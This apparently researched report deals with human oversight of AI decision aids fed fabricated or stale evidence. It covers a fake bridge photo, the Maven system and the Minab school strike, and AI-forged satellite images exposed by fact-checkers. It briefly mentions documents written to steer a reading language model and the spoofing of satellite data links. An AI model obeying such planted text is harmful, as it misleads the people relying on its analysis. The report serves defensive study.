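# Overseeing AI decision aids when their evidence may be fabricated by other AI

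## How evidence reaches an AI decision aid and where it can be faked

An AI decision aid analyses evidence and recommends an action or a judgement to a person who decides. The evidence may be satellite images, radar returns, ships' radio messages, intercepted calls or ordinary documents. Armed forces use such systems to sort more surveillance data than their analysts could look at, and hospitals use related ones. The overseer is the person responsible for checking the decision aid's recommendations and accepting, changing or rejecting them.

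Much of the worry about overseers is whether they can catch the machine's mistakes, but a decision aid can also analyse fabricated evidence correctly and still recommend something disastrous. Fabricated evidence is an image, sensor reading or document that someone has made or altered so that something false appears true. Producing it used to take skill and time, but it takes little of either with generative AI, which is software that produces new pictures, sound and text on request.

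### A bridge in Lancaster

On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England. A photograph spread on social media that seemed to show Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster, which carries the main line to Scotland, with part of its wall gone and rubble on the ground. Network Rail, which owns and runs the track, stopped trains for about an hour and a half while staff inspected the bridge, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The bridge was intact, but the stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight services. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) attributes the picture to a prankster using AI. CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a law firm's note from two weeks later, describes the photo's origin as still unverified and the use of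 AI as only suspected.

As far as the published accounts show, no decision aid was involved. People saw a picture and acted on it, and they were right to do so given what they knew at the time. Ten years earlier, Network Rail had received a true warning on the same main line, and the outcome was much worse.

On the morning of 31 December 2015, a driver reported a track defect on Lamington viaduct, which crosses the Clyde in southern Scotland. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Structural failure at Lamington viaduct* (2016) describes what followed. Trains crossed slowly while a maintenance team went to look. According to Network Rail's safety bulletin *Scour of bridge pier* (2016), issued a week later, the team found two small dips and judged the track fit for full speed. The next train in that direction crossed at about 110 mph. The team saw the track move violently, immediately imposed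 a speed limit, and closed the line after finding that the river had washed away the ground under the central pier. The line stayed closed for over seven weeks. The branch's chief inspector recalled Glanrhyd in Wales, where a train fell from a collapsed bridge in 1987 and four people died.

A needless stop delays trains, while a missed warning can kill a trainload of people. If p is the probability that the damage is real, stopping is the better choice whenever p times the harm from ignoring real damage exceeds (1 − p) times the harm from a needless stop. If, for illustration, ignoring real damage is 1,000 times as harmful as stopping needlessly, the controller should stop the trains at any p above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%.

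That is a sensible policy for a railway, but it also makes the railway easy to disrupt, since a hoaxer needs to create only a little doubt. When the decision is whether to attack someone, acting is the irreversible choice, so the threshold should be high and a forger has to come close to convincing the decision-maker. A fake that is good enough to disrupt a railway may therefore fail to trigger an attack.

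### From the event to the decision

The path from an event to a decision about it usually has seven stages: the event, a sensor, a transmission, an archive, the AI's analysis, a recommendation and a human decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) surveys military systems that cover much of this chain. One of them, MetaConstellation, from the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' signals and social media posts. Image-recognition models find and track vehicles, buildings and changes in terrain, while language models extract names, places and intentions from text. Palantir says the system can also answer questions in plain English and alert users when a condition they have set is met.

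Deception can begin before any sensor is involved. For example, an army can park an inflatable tank in a field so that even an accurate photo appears to show a real one. This trick is old and has little to do with generative AI.

What a satellite can record depends on its sensor. An optical satellite records light from the ground, so it needs daylight and a reasonably clear sky to photograph a street. A radar satellite sends out pulses of microwaves and forms an image from the echoes. NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* explains that its wavelengths, which run from centimetres to metres, are long enough to pass through cloud. It also works at night because it supplies its own illumination. At a wavelength of 5 cm, picking out detail 10 metres across from orbit would take an antenna about 4,250 metres long, so the satellite imitates one, called a "synthetic aperture", by combining echoes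 from many points along its path.

The result is grainy and does not look much like a photograph. Buildings can appear bright because the pulse bounces twice on its way back. To fool a specialist, a forger faking both views of the same street has to get two different kinds of physics right.

Some sensors only relay what their subject reports about itself. For example, ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and a crew can send false information.

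Transmission is a less obvious weak point. Terra and Aqua, two NASA satellites, send their readings down over a radio link that carries no cryptographic proof of where the signal came from. The link is deliberately open so that scientists can set up their own receiving stations. A NASA service turns the infrared readings into a map of active fires and sends alerts to users in more than 160 countries. *Firefly* (Salkield, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker near a ground station could overpower the satellite's signal and add false fires to the map. An attacker could also hide real ones. The study did not include trials with a particular transmitter, so it is an analysis of a weakness and not the record of an attack. It also lists a weather satellite launched in 2022 with the same kind of open link, so the weakness is not confined to old hardware.

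The archive, which here includes any public feed that a decision aid reads, is the easiest place to insert false evidence. The Lancaster picture entered this way. Whoever posted it needed only a social media account, not a satellite, a radio or access to anyone's network. A genuine photograph with a false date or place attached can enter the same way.

Later in the chain, someone can aim the fabrication at the AI itself, for example by writing a document to steer the language model that will read it. By the time a recommendation reaches the overseer, the system may have reduced the evidence to a sentence, a mark on a map and a score. An overseer who sees only that output has no way of noticing that something went wrong earlier in the chain. Wood and colleagues warn that the way a system presents its advice can dispose people to accept it, and that people are prone to automation bias, the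 tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

### Misread, out of date or fabricated

Three different failures can produce the same bad recommendation.

The AI may misread true evidence. Wood and colleagues give the example of software that listens to intercepted speech. If poorly trained, it could mistake a harmless local expression for something suspicious. People also misread true evidence. The dips at Lamington were real, but the team on the spot took them for a minor track fault.

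The evidence may also be out of date. A picture of an undamaged bridge taken the day before a flood is genuine, and the AI may read it correctly, but it doesn't show whether a train can safely cross after the flood.

Someone may also have fabricated the evidence, and the remedies for misread or outdated evidence don't solve this problem. A second analyst or a better model often catches a misreading, but will read a good forgery just as the first did. A more recent image fixes staleness, but a forger can supply a recent image too.

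Confidence scores don't help detect fakes either. If an image-recognition model reports 97% confidence that a wall has collapsed, the score measures how closely the image matches collapsed walls, not whether it is a real photograph of that wall. A forger can even raise the score by making the rubble slightly more obvious than real rubble tends to be.

### Four kinds of check

An overseer who suspects a fake can do four things, and the Lancaster picture is a convenient one to try them on.

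The most natural way to check an image is to examine its content. For a photograph of a damaged bridge, this means checking whether the shadows agree, whether the stonework matches older photographs of the bridge, and whether a small earthquake could have caused the damage. Detectors, which are software that classifies an image as real or AI-generated or marks the altered part, also examine content. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, which begins with the Lancaster case, hold that no detector's result is sufficient on its own. A more fundamental problem with examining content is that each improvement in generators removes some of the signs that an image is fake.

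Checking provenance means finding out where an item came from and who handled it. Some files carry a provenance record of their origin and edits, often with a cryptographic signature. More often, the overseer has to trace who first posted the picture. At Lancaster this check would have been far too slow, because the picture's origin was still unknown two weeks later. Knowing that the origin is unknown still helps, because the overseer can then give the picture the same weight as an anonymous phone call.

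Network Rail treated the image in roughly this way. Lord Hendy, the rail minister, described the procedure in a written answer of 22 December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025). Staff handled the image like any unconfirmed report from the public. They slowed or stopped trains and sent people to inspect, while comparing the report with drivers' accounts, CCTV and the instruments that monitor structures. This is corroboration, which means support for a claim from another source. It has a large advantage over examining the picture because it works however good the fake is.

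The remaining check tests how far the recommendation depends on the doubtful item. The overseer removes the picture and sees what the decision aid recommends without it. At Lancaster that would have left a small earthquake and no other report of damage, so the case for stopping trains rested entirely on one post. If three drivers had already reported a rough ride, the trains should have stopped even if the picture was fake. This check needs no forensic skill, and it shows the overseer where the other three checks are worth the time. But the decision aid must be able to run again without a given input, and the overseer must know which inputs it used.

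### What a picture is worth when someone might have faked it

Corroboration sounds like common sense, and common sense gets it wrong fairly often. The arithmetic is short enough to do in full.

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Beliefs go in as odds, so that a 10% probability becomes odds of 1 to 9. The rule, a form of Bayes' theorem that Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets out for evidence in court, is then a single multiplication:

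*odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it*

Suppose a decision aid reports that a satellite image shows damage from an attack. If an attack happened, such an image would appear with probability 0.9. If none happened, it would appear through honest error, such as a misread shadow, with probability 0.01. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. An overseer who started at odds of 1 to 9 for an attack moves to 90 to 9, or 10 to 1, which is a probability of about 91%.

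Now suppose an adversary wants people to believe in an attack and would fake the image with probability 0.2 if none had happened. Without an attack, the image can then appear through forgery (0.2) or, if nobody forges it, through honest error (0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008). The total is 0.208, so the ratio drops from 90 to 0.9 / 0.208, about 4.3. The overseer should then put the probability of an attack at 32%.

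A better camera would barely help. Even with no honest error, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and belief would rise only from 32% to 33%. Almost all of the remaining doubt comes from the forger, so only something that bears on the forger can change it much.

Suppose a second image, also showing damage, arrives through a channel that the same forger controls. A forger who fakes one image will fake both, so the probability of seeing the pair without an attack is still about 0.2, and the second image adds no support for an attack. The ratio even falls slightly, to about 4.0, because real cameras sometimes miss real damage, while a forger always supplies both images. If the second image comes through a channel that the forger cannot reach, it contributes its full ratio of 90, and belief in an attack rises to 98%.

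| What the overseer has (invented figures) | Combined likelihood ratio | Belief in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No image | none | 10% |
| One image, no possible forger | 90 | 91% |
| One image, possible forger | 4.3 | 32% |
| Two images, same forger controls both channels | 4.0 | 31% |
| Two images, one from a channel the forger cannot reach | 389 | 98% |
| One image, while the channel out of reach shows no damage | 0.4 | 5% |

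The last row matters as much as the one above it, because belief in the damage falls below where it started when a source the forger can't reach should show damage but doesn't. How far it falls depends on how likely the source was to show the damage. At Lamington, the inspection found no serious defect in the track, but the damage was at the foot of a pier in a river. The inspection would probably have come out the same with or without that damage, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

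Multiplying the ratios is valid only when the sources are independent, meaning that no single error or forger could make more than one of them wrong. The encyclopedia describes the trial of Sally Clark, an English mother whose two infant sons had died. An expert witness took a figure of 1 in 8,543 for one cot death in such a family, squared it, and told the jury that two would happen by chance once in 73 million. Squaring assumes that the deaths were unconnected, but shared genes or surroundings could easily have predisposed both children to cot death. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict.

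The connection can be just as hard to see in satellite data. Salkield and colleagues list a flood-tracking company and a water-forecasting company that both rely on Terra and Aqua, the satellites behind NASA's fire map. Because their products have different names, formats and customers, an overseer who found two such services in agreement might count them as independent sources, even though both depend on the same radio link. Instead of counting sources, the overseer needs to know how many separate things a forger would have had to break.

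The 0.2 is the least certain number in the example, because nobody can look it up. Philosophers have done useful work on what it should reflect. Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. He compares them to harmless snakes that have the colouring of venomous ones. The more of these snakes there are, the less reliably the colouring indicates venom. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, thinks the right measure is the propensity for convincing fakes to turn up, which depends largely on ability and motive together. Harris rejects counting the fakes in circulation, and also rejects using the mere ability to make them, since people have always been able to lie and testimony survives. Because motive matters, a video of a politician using a slur deserves more suspicion than one of the same politician uttering a platitude,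 though both are equally easy to fake.

A genuine picture therefore loses most of its force as evidence if somebody would have faked it had the event not happened, even if no fake of that event exists. Truthful witnesses become less credible because others could forge the same evidence. Harris's main consolation is that the damage is worst in unfamiliar channels, because people have reason to believe what comes through a trusted one. This supports checking provenance, but only as long as the forger stays out of the trusted channel.

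Harris's view also explains why the timing at Lancaster was effective, whether or not anyone planned it. An earthquake makes real damage to a bridge more probable, so a controller starts from higher odds of damage. It also gives pranksters a reason to fake damage, which lowers the likelihood ratio of any picture that turns up.

One can fairly object that a calculation based on guesses of 0.2 and 1 to 9 only looks rigorous. The encyclopedia treats the choice of starting odds as a standing problem for using probability in court, and the choice is no easier in an operations room. The sensible response is to vary the guess and see whether the decision changes. With a 5% chance of forgery, the single image raises the overseer's estimate to 63%. With a 50% chance, it raises the estimate to 17%. A railway controller whose threshold is 0.1% should stop the trains at either figure, and need not settle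 whether the picture is real first. Someone who will order a strike only at 95% should refuse at either figure and look for a source that the forger cannot reach.

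## The Maven Smart System and the Minab school strike, 2026

The US military finds and ranks many of its targets with a decision aid called the Maven Smart System. Palantir, which also makes MetaConstellation, builds it under a programme that the Pentagon started in 2017 to sort through drone footage with software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the system has about 80,000 users. CSIS also credits it with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as they could have struck without it.

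On the first morning of that war, 28 February 2026, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people. The intelligence behind the strike was genuine but years out of date. The case shows in unusual detail how a bad input can pass through a chain of people and software without anyone stopping it.

### From data feed to proposed target

Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, connected its version of Maven to 179 data sources in 2024, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown a good deal. The feeds include drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering such data and 3% analysing it.

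Maven's computer-vision models first search live satellite and drone video for possible targets and mark each one with a yellow box on the user's screen. Human analysts remain responsible for confirming or correcting the labels. In 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Defense Department figures in Air Force Times. CSIS describes large improvements since then.

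The next step is data fusion, or putting everything known about a place on one map. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* explains that Maven compares public material with classified databases, probably including those of the Defense Intelligence Agency, to identify possible targets. A building can therefore become a proposed target because of an old database entry, even if no camera has recently recorded anything suspicious there.

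Language models were added last, in late 2024. They let users ask questions in ordinary English, and a former Maven technology chief told Manson that they can also process thousands of detections and find patterns over time. The model was Anthropic's Claude until a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over terms of use in 2026. Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes commanders using the combined system to list targets and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One regards Claude as a sophisticated interface that does not itself recommend targets. The distinction may matter less to an overseer than it seems, because even a model that only summarises can lead a reviewer to rely on its summary instead of the original picture.

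Once the user selects a target, the same screen shows the aircraft or weapons within reach and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems.

The software is part of a longer human procedure, which Defense One describes following Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with lists of places, such as schools, that nobody may strike. A specialist matches targets to weapons, a lawyer advises the commander, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff issue the orders. Pentagon policy requires a human to select every target. Intelligence staff do most of the checking of what a building is when they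 build the database, possibly years before the strike, and the people responsible for later steps largely accept the result.

### How long a reviewer has

Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, according to Manson's account in GZERO Media (2026). The time available to check each target depends on how many people are checking.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the Iraq war. The corps used about 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000. If 20 people reviewed targets for 12 hours a day without a break, with one person to each target, they would have 14,400 minutes a day. That allows 14 minutes and 24 seconds per target at 1,000 targets a day, or 2 minutes and 53 seconds at 5,000.

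| Reviewers, each working 12 hours | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 min 24 s | 2 min 53 s |
| 200 | 2 h 24 min | 28 min 48 s |
| 2,000 | 24 h | 4 h 48 min |

Three minutes is enough time to look at an image and read its date, but not to order a new image or get an answer from another agency.

These are averages for an imagined team, and Central Command may well have had more reviewers. Processing a target also differs from striking it. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day, which would give the team of 20 about 42 minutes for each. On the first day, with over 1,000 strikes, the team would again have had about 14 minutes for each.

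The military says commanders always make the final decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Manson accepts that people give the approvals but argues that the pace is eroding their ability to verify and cross-check. She describes an army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each item. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that automation bias could turn approval into a formality. Researchers have tested that bias in experiments, but one targeter's story can't show how common it is.

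The two positions are compatible. A policy that a human must select every target sets no minimum for what the human must check first, so someone who clicks "accept" after three seconds has complied with it. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the evidence it gives is about speed and staffing. Judging rigour would require a count of the wrong targets that people approved, which CSIS does not provide.

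### The school beside the naval base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and the base inside a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* notes that an outdoor play area was publicly visible on Google Earth from 2017, nine years before the strike.

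On 4 March, within days of the strike, the American broadcaster NPR used commercial satellite images to argue that outdated targeting information might explain it (*Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported*, carried by Michigan Public). A week later, The New York Times (2026) reported the military investigation's preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and that the target data was out of date. Officials told the paper that human error was more likely to be the cause than new technology.

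Early accounts of the target conflicted. One person familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Later accounts describe the entry as a Revolutionary Guard or naval facility.

In 2019 an American analyst flagged the change in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, adds that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database.

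The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery in use was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, three years after the fence was in place, and was recent enough to show the fence and the separate entrance. The military label was older than the imagery, and it remained because nobody used the imagery to question it. In that case, Minab combined two of the faults that can spoil genuine evidence: the data was stale, and people misread it.

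In July, CNN's sources gave a harsher account, which Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. They said that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Analysts had been unable to update every entry in time.

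The official findings have been slow to appear. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and Central Command was still holding it in July. The military had also not ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence again. CNN's sources called that omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike. One official said the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay reflected failures going back years.

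The most detailed later account is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which drew on officials familiar with the internal inquiry. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a summary for the Ukrainian outlet Focus, reports that the Pentagon had cut its teams for limiting civilian harm by about 90%. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on the team checked the Minab site before the strike.

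### What is known about Maven's part

US forces used Maven heavily in the opening strikes, and the school was on an approved target list. It is still not public whether Maven proposed the school, ranked it or only displayed an entry that people had already approved. Democracy Now! reported that the Pentagon was investigating the question.

The database entry is probably older than Project Maven, which began in 2017. The school and the base had separated by 2016, so Maven can hardly have caused the original misclassification. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes former officials who blame the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* finds that Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target.

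Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the site was added to an AI-generated list without adequate human supervision, but he also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. These statements could both be true if software assembled the list from entries that people had written long before. In that case, the software would have copied an existing error into the list alongside sound entries.

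Bloomberg's main addition is that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to spot outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself, according to Калинин. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software caused the strike. Both accounts could be accurate, which is troubling because it would mean some staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir did not consider the software's job.

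Semafor suggests that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can process far more information than human analysts and the change was visible in satellite pictures. That is plausible for a system told to compare old and new pictures of every target, but no published account shows that Maven was making this comparison for Minab. The 2019 note was in a separate tool, and a model could not have considered the note without receiving it.

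How far speed was to blame is harder to settle. Defense One argues that Maven let targeting run faster than people could validate it. But reviewers had years to correct the entry and looked at the building more than once, so a lack of time in February can't be the whole explanation. Still, the warnings did come up before the strike and were passed over by commanders who wanted targets quickly. Maven may have contributed indirectly. A force that can strike 1,000 targets on the first day needs ten times as many freshly checked entries as one that can strike 100, and the software speeds up everything else without supplying the extra checking.

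### Checks that could have caught it

The easiest check is to look at when the building was last imaged and when someone last confirmed what it was. At Minab the two dates seem to have differed, and the date of confirmation was the one that mattered. A system that shows a single "last updated" field could hide the difference.

Old data can seem acceptable for any one building and still be dangerous across a list. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 200 military sites becomes civilian each year. After ten years without a check, the chance that a given site is still military is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95.1%. A commander who requires 95% confidence would approve every site on a list of 1,000, including about 49 that had become civilian.

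Software can quickly sort a target list by the age of its data, so a small team could focus on the oldest entries. If 500 of 5,000 targets had old data, the 20 reviewers from the earlier example would have almost 29 minutes for each, provided they skipped the rest.

Current imagery would have been stronger evidence than a date. A reviewer who compared a new picture with one from 2013 would have seen the wall and the separate entrance. An aerial picture might not reveal what a building is for, but the play area strongly suggested a school. Public sources could have confirmed this, and Semafor reports that analysts either missed publicly available information about the school or failed to add it to the database.

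The target information came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Central Command could also have checked it against data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which specialises in maps and satellite imagery, but Defense One concludes that it apparently failed to do so. Such a check is useful only if the second agency made its own observations.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions before an attack, as the laws of war require. Feasibility is easier to judge here than usual because NPR's reporters did much of the checking in four days with commercial pictures. However, they knew which building to look at, unlike someone reviewing thousands of targets.

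All of these checks depend on someone acting on the result. If CNN's sources are right, the check on dates worked at Minab. Senior people knew about the warnings, but commanders could proceed without having the entries rechecked. An automatic block on targets with expired confirmations would have been harder to bypass. It would also have delayed strikes on genuine military sites, and the commanders wanted to avoid that delay.

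### If the picture had been a forgery

An overseer who accepts an input without rechecking it will miss an error whether the input is outdated or forged. The Minab strike is good evidence of this, because the input had been wrong for about ten years and no one who handled it noticed. But we can't conclude from the strike that more careful reviewers would also have caught a forgery, because forgeries defeat some of the checks that work on old data.

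The date is the clearest example. An old file usually has a correct date, while a forger can give a fake whatever date will attract the least attention. If reviewers sort their list by age and concentrate on the oldest entries, they will spend the least time on a forged image dated last week. A new satellite image ordered by the overseer still helps, as does another agency's data, provided the forger can't influence the source.

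Archived public images might be more useful against forgery than against neglect. Someone who wants a depot to pass for a school can add a playground to a current image, but would struggle to alter copies from 2017 that other people have already saved. The natural lesson of Minab is to hold fire at any sign of children, and a military that does so gives its enemies a reason to fake those signs.

After the Minab strike, people also disputed whether some of the evidence was fabricated. Cohen reports that in July President Trump suggested, without offering evidence, that AI might have produced the satellite pictures in which pieces of a US missile are visible. A photograph of the Minab graves was disputed too. But the case for American responsibility doesn't depend on any single picture. Some of the public evidence came from Iranian sources with an obvious interest, including a Mehr news agency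 video, verified by the New York Times, that shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval base. Within a week of the strike, however, the US military's own damage assessment had also indicated that the United States struck the school. Iranian forgers had no evident access to that assessment, and the military had good reason to want a different result.

In August 2026 a US special operations leader warned that AI-enabled deception threatens future operations and raises the chances of a large conflict. *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) also reports officials' view that the information environment is already "much less transparent" than it used to be and that AI will make it worse. With a system like Maven, a reviewer who has three minutes per target can't investigate 179 feeds, but could find out which one or two inputs a recommendation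 depends on and check those through another channel. At Minab that would have meant asking where the military label came from and when anyone had last confirmed it.

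## Fake satellite images in the 2026 Iran war and how investigators exposed them

In the first days of the Iran war, *Tehran Times*, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, posted two satellite images on X that appeared to show an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike destroyed it. The post drew over 950,000 views, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026), and an AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn puts the image's total views across social media in the millions.

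Fact-checkers in several countries showed within days that the "after" picture was fake. They used open-source verification, which means checking a claim with publicly or commercially available material, in steps that others can repeat. According to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*, The New York Times counted more than 110 AI-generated pictures and videos in the first two weeks of the war.

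Satellite images suit forgers because few people know what a real one looks like. Symeon Papadopoulos, who studies media verification at the Greek research institute CERTH, told DW that most people would miss a small change to one. Anyone can copy a real image from Google Earth and have an AI tool add craters, but Brady Africk, an open-source analyst, thinks people also assume satellite images are hard to fake because they are difficult to capture.

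### A base in the wrong country

Most people see a picture only after it has been reposted, so investigators usually begin by looking for the first publisher. DW and AFP both name *Tehran Times* as a publisher of the radar picture. The paper may not have been the first to post it, but it is aligned with one side in the war and had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The claim could still be true, because Iran was firing missiles at American bases.

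Investigators then had to find the original picture. The Australian fact-checker Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, identified the "before" image as a Google Maps view of the US Fifth Fleet's base in Manama, Bahrain, about 140 km from Al Udeid, the base in Qatar. The Gulf has few large American bases, so anyone with a free map can compare the outlines of the buildings with each of them. The real radar in Qatar is also visible in satellite images. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, found many differences between it and a picture, supposedly of its ruins, that an X account posted on 3 March.

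DW matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth image dated 10 February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. Dawn describes a row of cars parked in identical positions in the authentic photo and the manipulated one. Cars move, so the "after" picture could hardly come from a different day. If each of 20 parking bays were equally likely to be full or empty, all 20 would match by chance about once in a million times. Real car parks fill in patterns, so a chance match is more likely than that, but an exact match a year later and after a missile strike is still not believable.

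The comparison also revealed what the forger had added. Summers found buildings at the top and bottom of the "after" picture that were missing from the "before" picture, and DW noticed that structures had changed shape. Google's SynthID tool then detected a watermark, a hidden signal that Google's generators put into their output. The tool reported that Google AI had made "all or part" of the image but did not specify which part, which investigators could identify from the archived original.

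Another fake image from the same war purported to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed the outline of an aircraft painted on the ground in Iran. One post of it received more than 224,000 reactions and 12,000 shares, according to Islam, who checked it for the fact-checking site Dismislab. The analyst Tal Hagin pointed out that the coordinates printed on the image were gibberish. Anyone can make this check, since a latitude can't exceed 90 degrees and Iran lies roughly between 25 and 40 degrees north. But it is also the easiest check for a forger to beat, by typing in the right coordinates.

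The people who exposed the Qatar picture mostly worked separately. The Decoder credits Hagin, while AI Incident Database's *Tehran Times* credits AFP and the Iranian fact-checkers Factnameh. Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* reports that BBC Verify also found the original from February 2025. Readers could check the picture themselves by looking at the cars in Google Earth, so they did not have to trust any one investigator.

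Both bases were in fact damaged. Al Jazeera reported that two ballistic missiles struck Al Udeid, and genuine satellite pictures showed damage at Manama, including to the white dome visible in the fake. The details did not match the forger's version. Anyone who concluded from the fake pictures that the attacks never happened would have been wrong about both bases. An overseer therefore needs to judge separately whether a picture is authentic and whether the event it shows took place.

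### The fire at Niamey

A month before the war, militants attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger's capital. Pictures that seemed to show the main civilian terminal on fire spread online. The satellite company Vantor, formerly Maxar, had photographed the airport with its GeoEye-1 satellite that same day, 29 January. Its staff compared features on the ground and found that the smoke and flames were AI-generated. "In fact, it was not even the right airport," Stephen Wood of Vantor's News Bureau says in SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*.

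Vantor's picture is a stronger refutation than the one in Bahrain because it doesn't depend on finding the forger's original. It would have worked just as well if the forger had started from an unpublished photo or generated the whole scene. But a same-day picture can disprove a fire only if the satellite passed over after the fire supposedly started. The mismatch between the two airports doesn't depend on that timing.

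Vantor benefits from stories in which the satellite images it sells expose a fake, but that is no reason to doubt this one. The company was lucky, though, to have a satellite photographing Niamey on the right day.

### Steps that others can repeat

Investigators' work on these images can be arranged into a step-by-step method that an overseer can use on any image a decision aid relies on.

Source tracing means following an image back to its first publisher and asking how that person could have obtained it. For a commercial satellite image, the answer should include the satellite's name and the capture time, which established companies supply along with a record of who has handled the image. An investigator can check the caption against the satellite's abilities. WorldView-1, for example, records only in black and white, so at least the colours are false in any colour image from it. Public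 catalogues also list satellites' orbits as two-line element sets, which anyone can use to calculate whether the satellite was above the horizon at the stated time.

Geolocation means using a picture's content to work out where it was taken. Investigators match roads, roof shapes and coastlines with maps and other pictures. Chronolocation means working out when a picture was taken, using shadows, vegetation, weather or building work.

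To compare over time, investigators place the image in a series of dated pictures of the same spot. Any difference from the previous picture needs an explanation, and so does anything that should have changed but hasn't, like the cars at Manama. An intact roof in a picture from the following week is evidence against a photo showing the building in ruins, because a bombed building takes longer than that to repair.

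Investigators can check a suspect image against pictures from other companies' satellites. In August 2026 the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that Yandex Maps, a Russian service, had covered a military site near St Petersburg with copied squares of forest. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, found the buildings in other providers' images. Strick also recalls a 2013 case in which an analyst bought an aerial picture of Volkel air base in the Netherlands and found that someone had replaced the weapons store with trees, fields and invented roads. The comparison works only if the pictures come from different satellites, and several online maps buy theirs from the same companies.

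Investigators also have to save what they find, because posts disappear. The standard guide is the Berkeley Protocol, which the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN Human Rights Office published in 2020. It tells investigators to save the web address, the page, the original file and any information embedded in it, and to note who collected them and when. They also compute a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file. Changing even one pixel produces a different hash, so a court can later confirm that the file is the one the investigator saved, though the hash can't show that the picture was genuine.

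The equivalent for a decision aid is to keep every input as it arrived. If the system stores only its own summary, nobody can later compare details such as the cars in the images.

### Telling the time from a shadow

The shadow check involves a little trigonometry. Suppose that a picture shows a 10 m mast on flat ground with a shadow 14.3 m long. The height of the sun above the horizon follows from the two lengths:

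*tan(sun's height) = 10 / 14.3 = 0.70, so the sun's height is 35 degrees*

The caption gives a place and a time, from which the investigator can work out where the sun should have been. Free websites do this, but the formula is short:

*sin(sun's height) = sin φ × sin δ + cos φ × cos δ × cos H*

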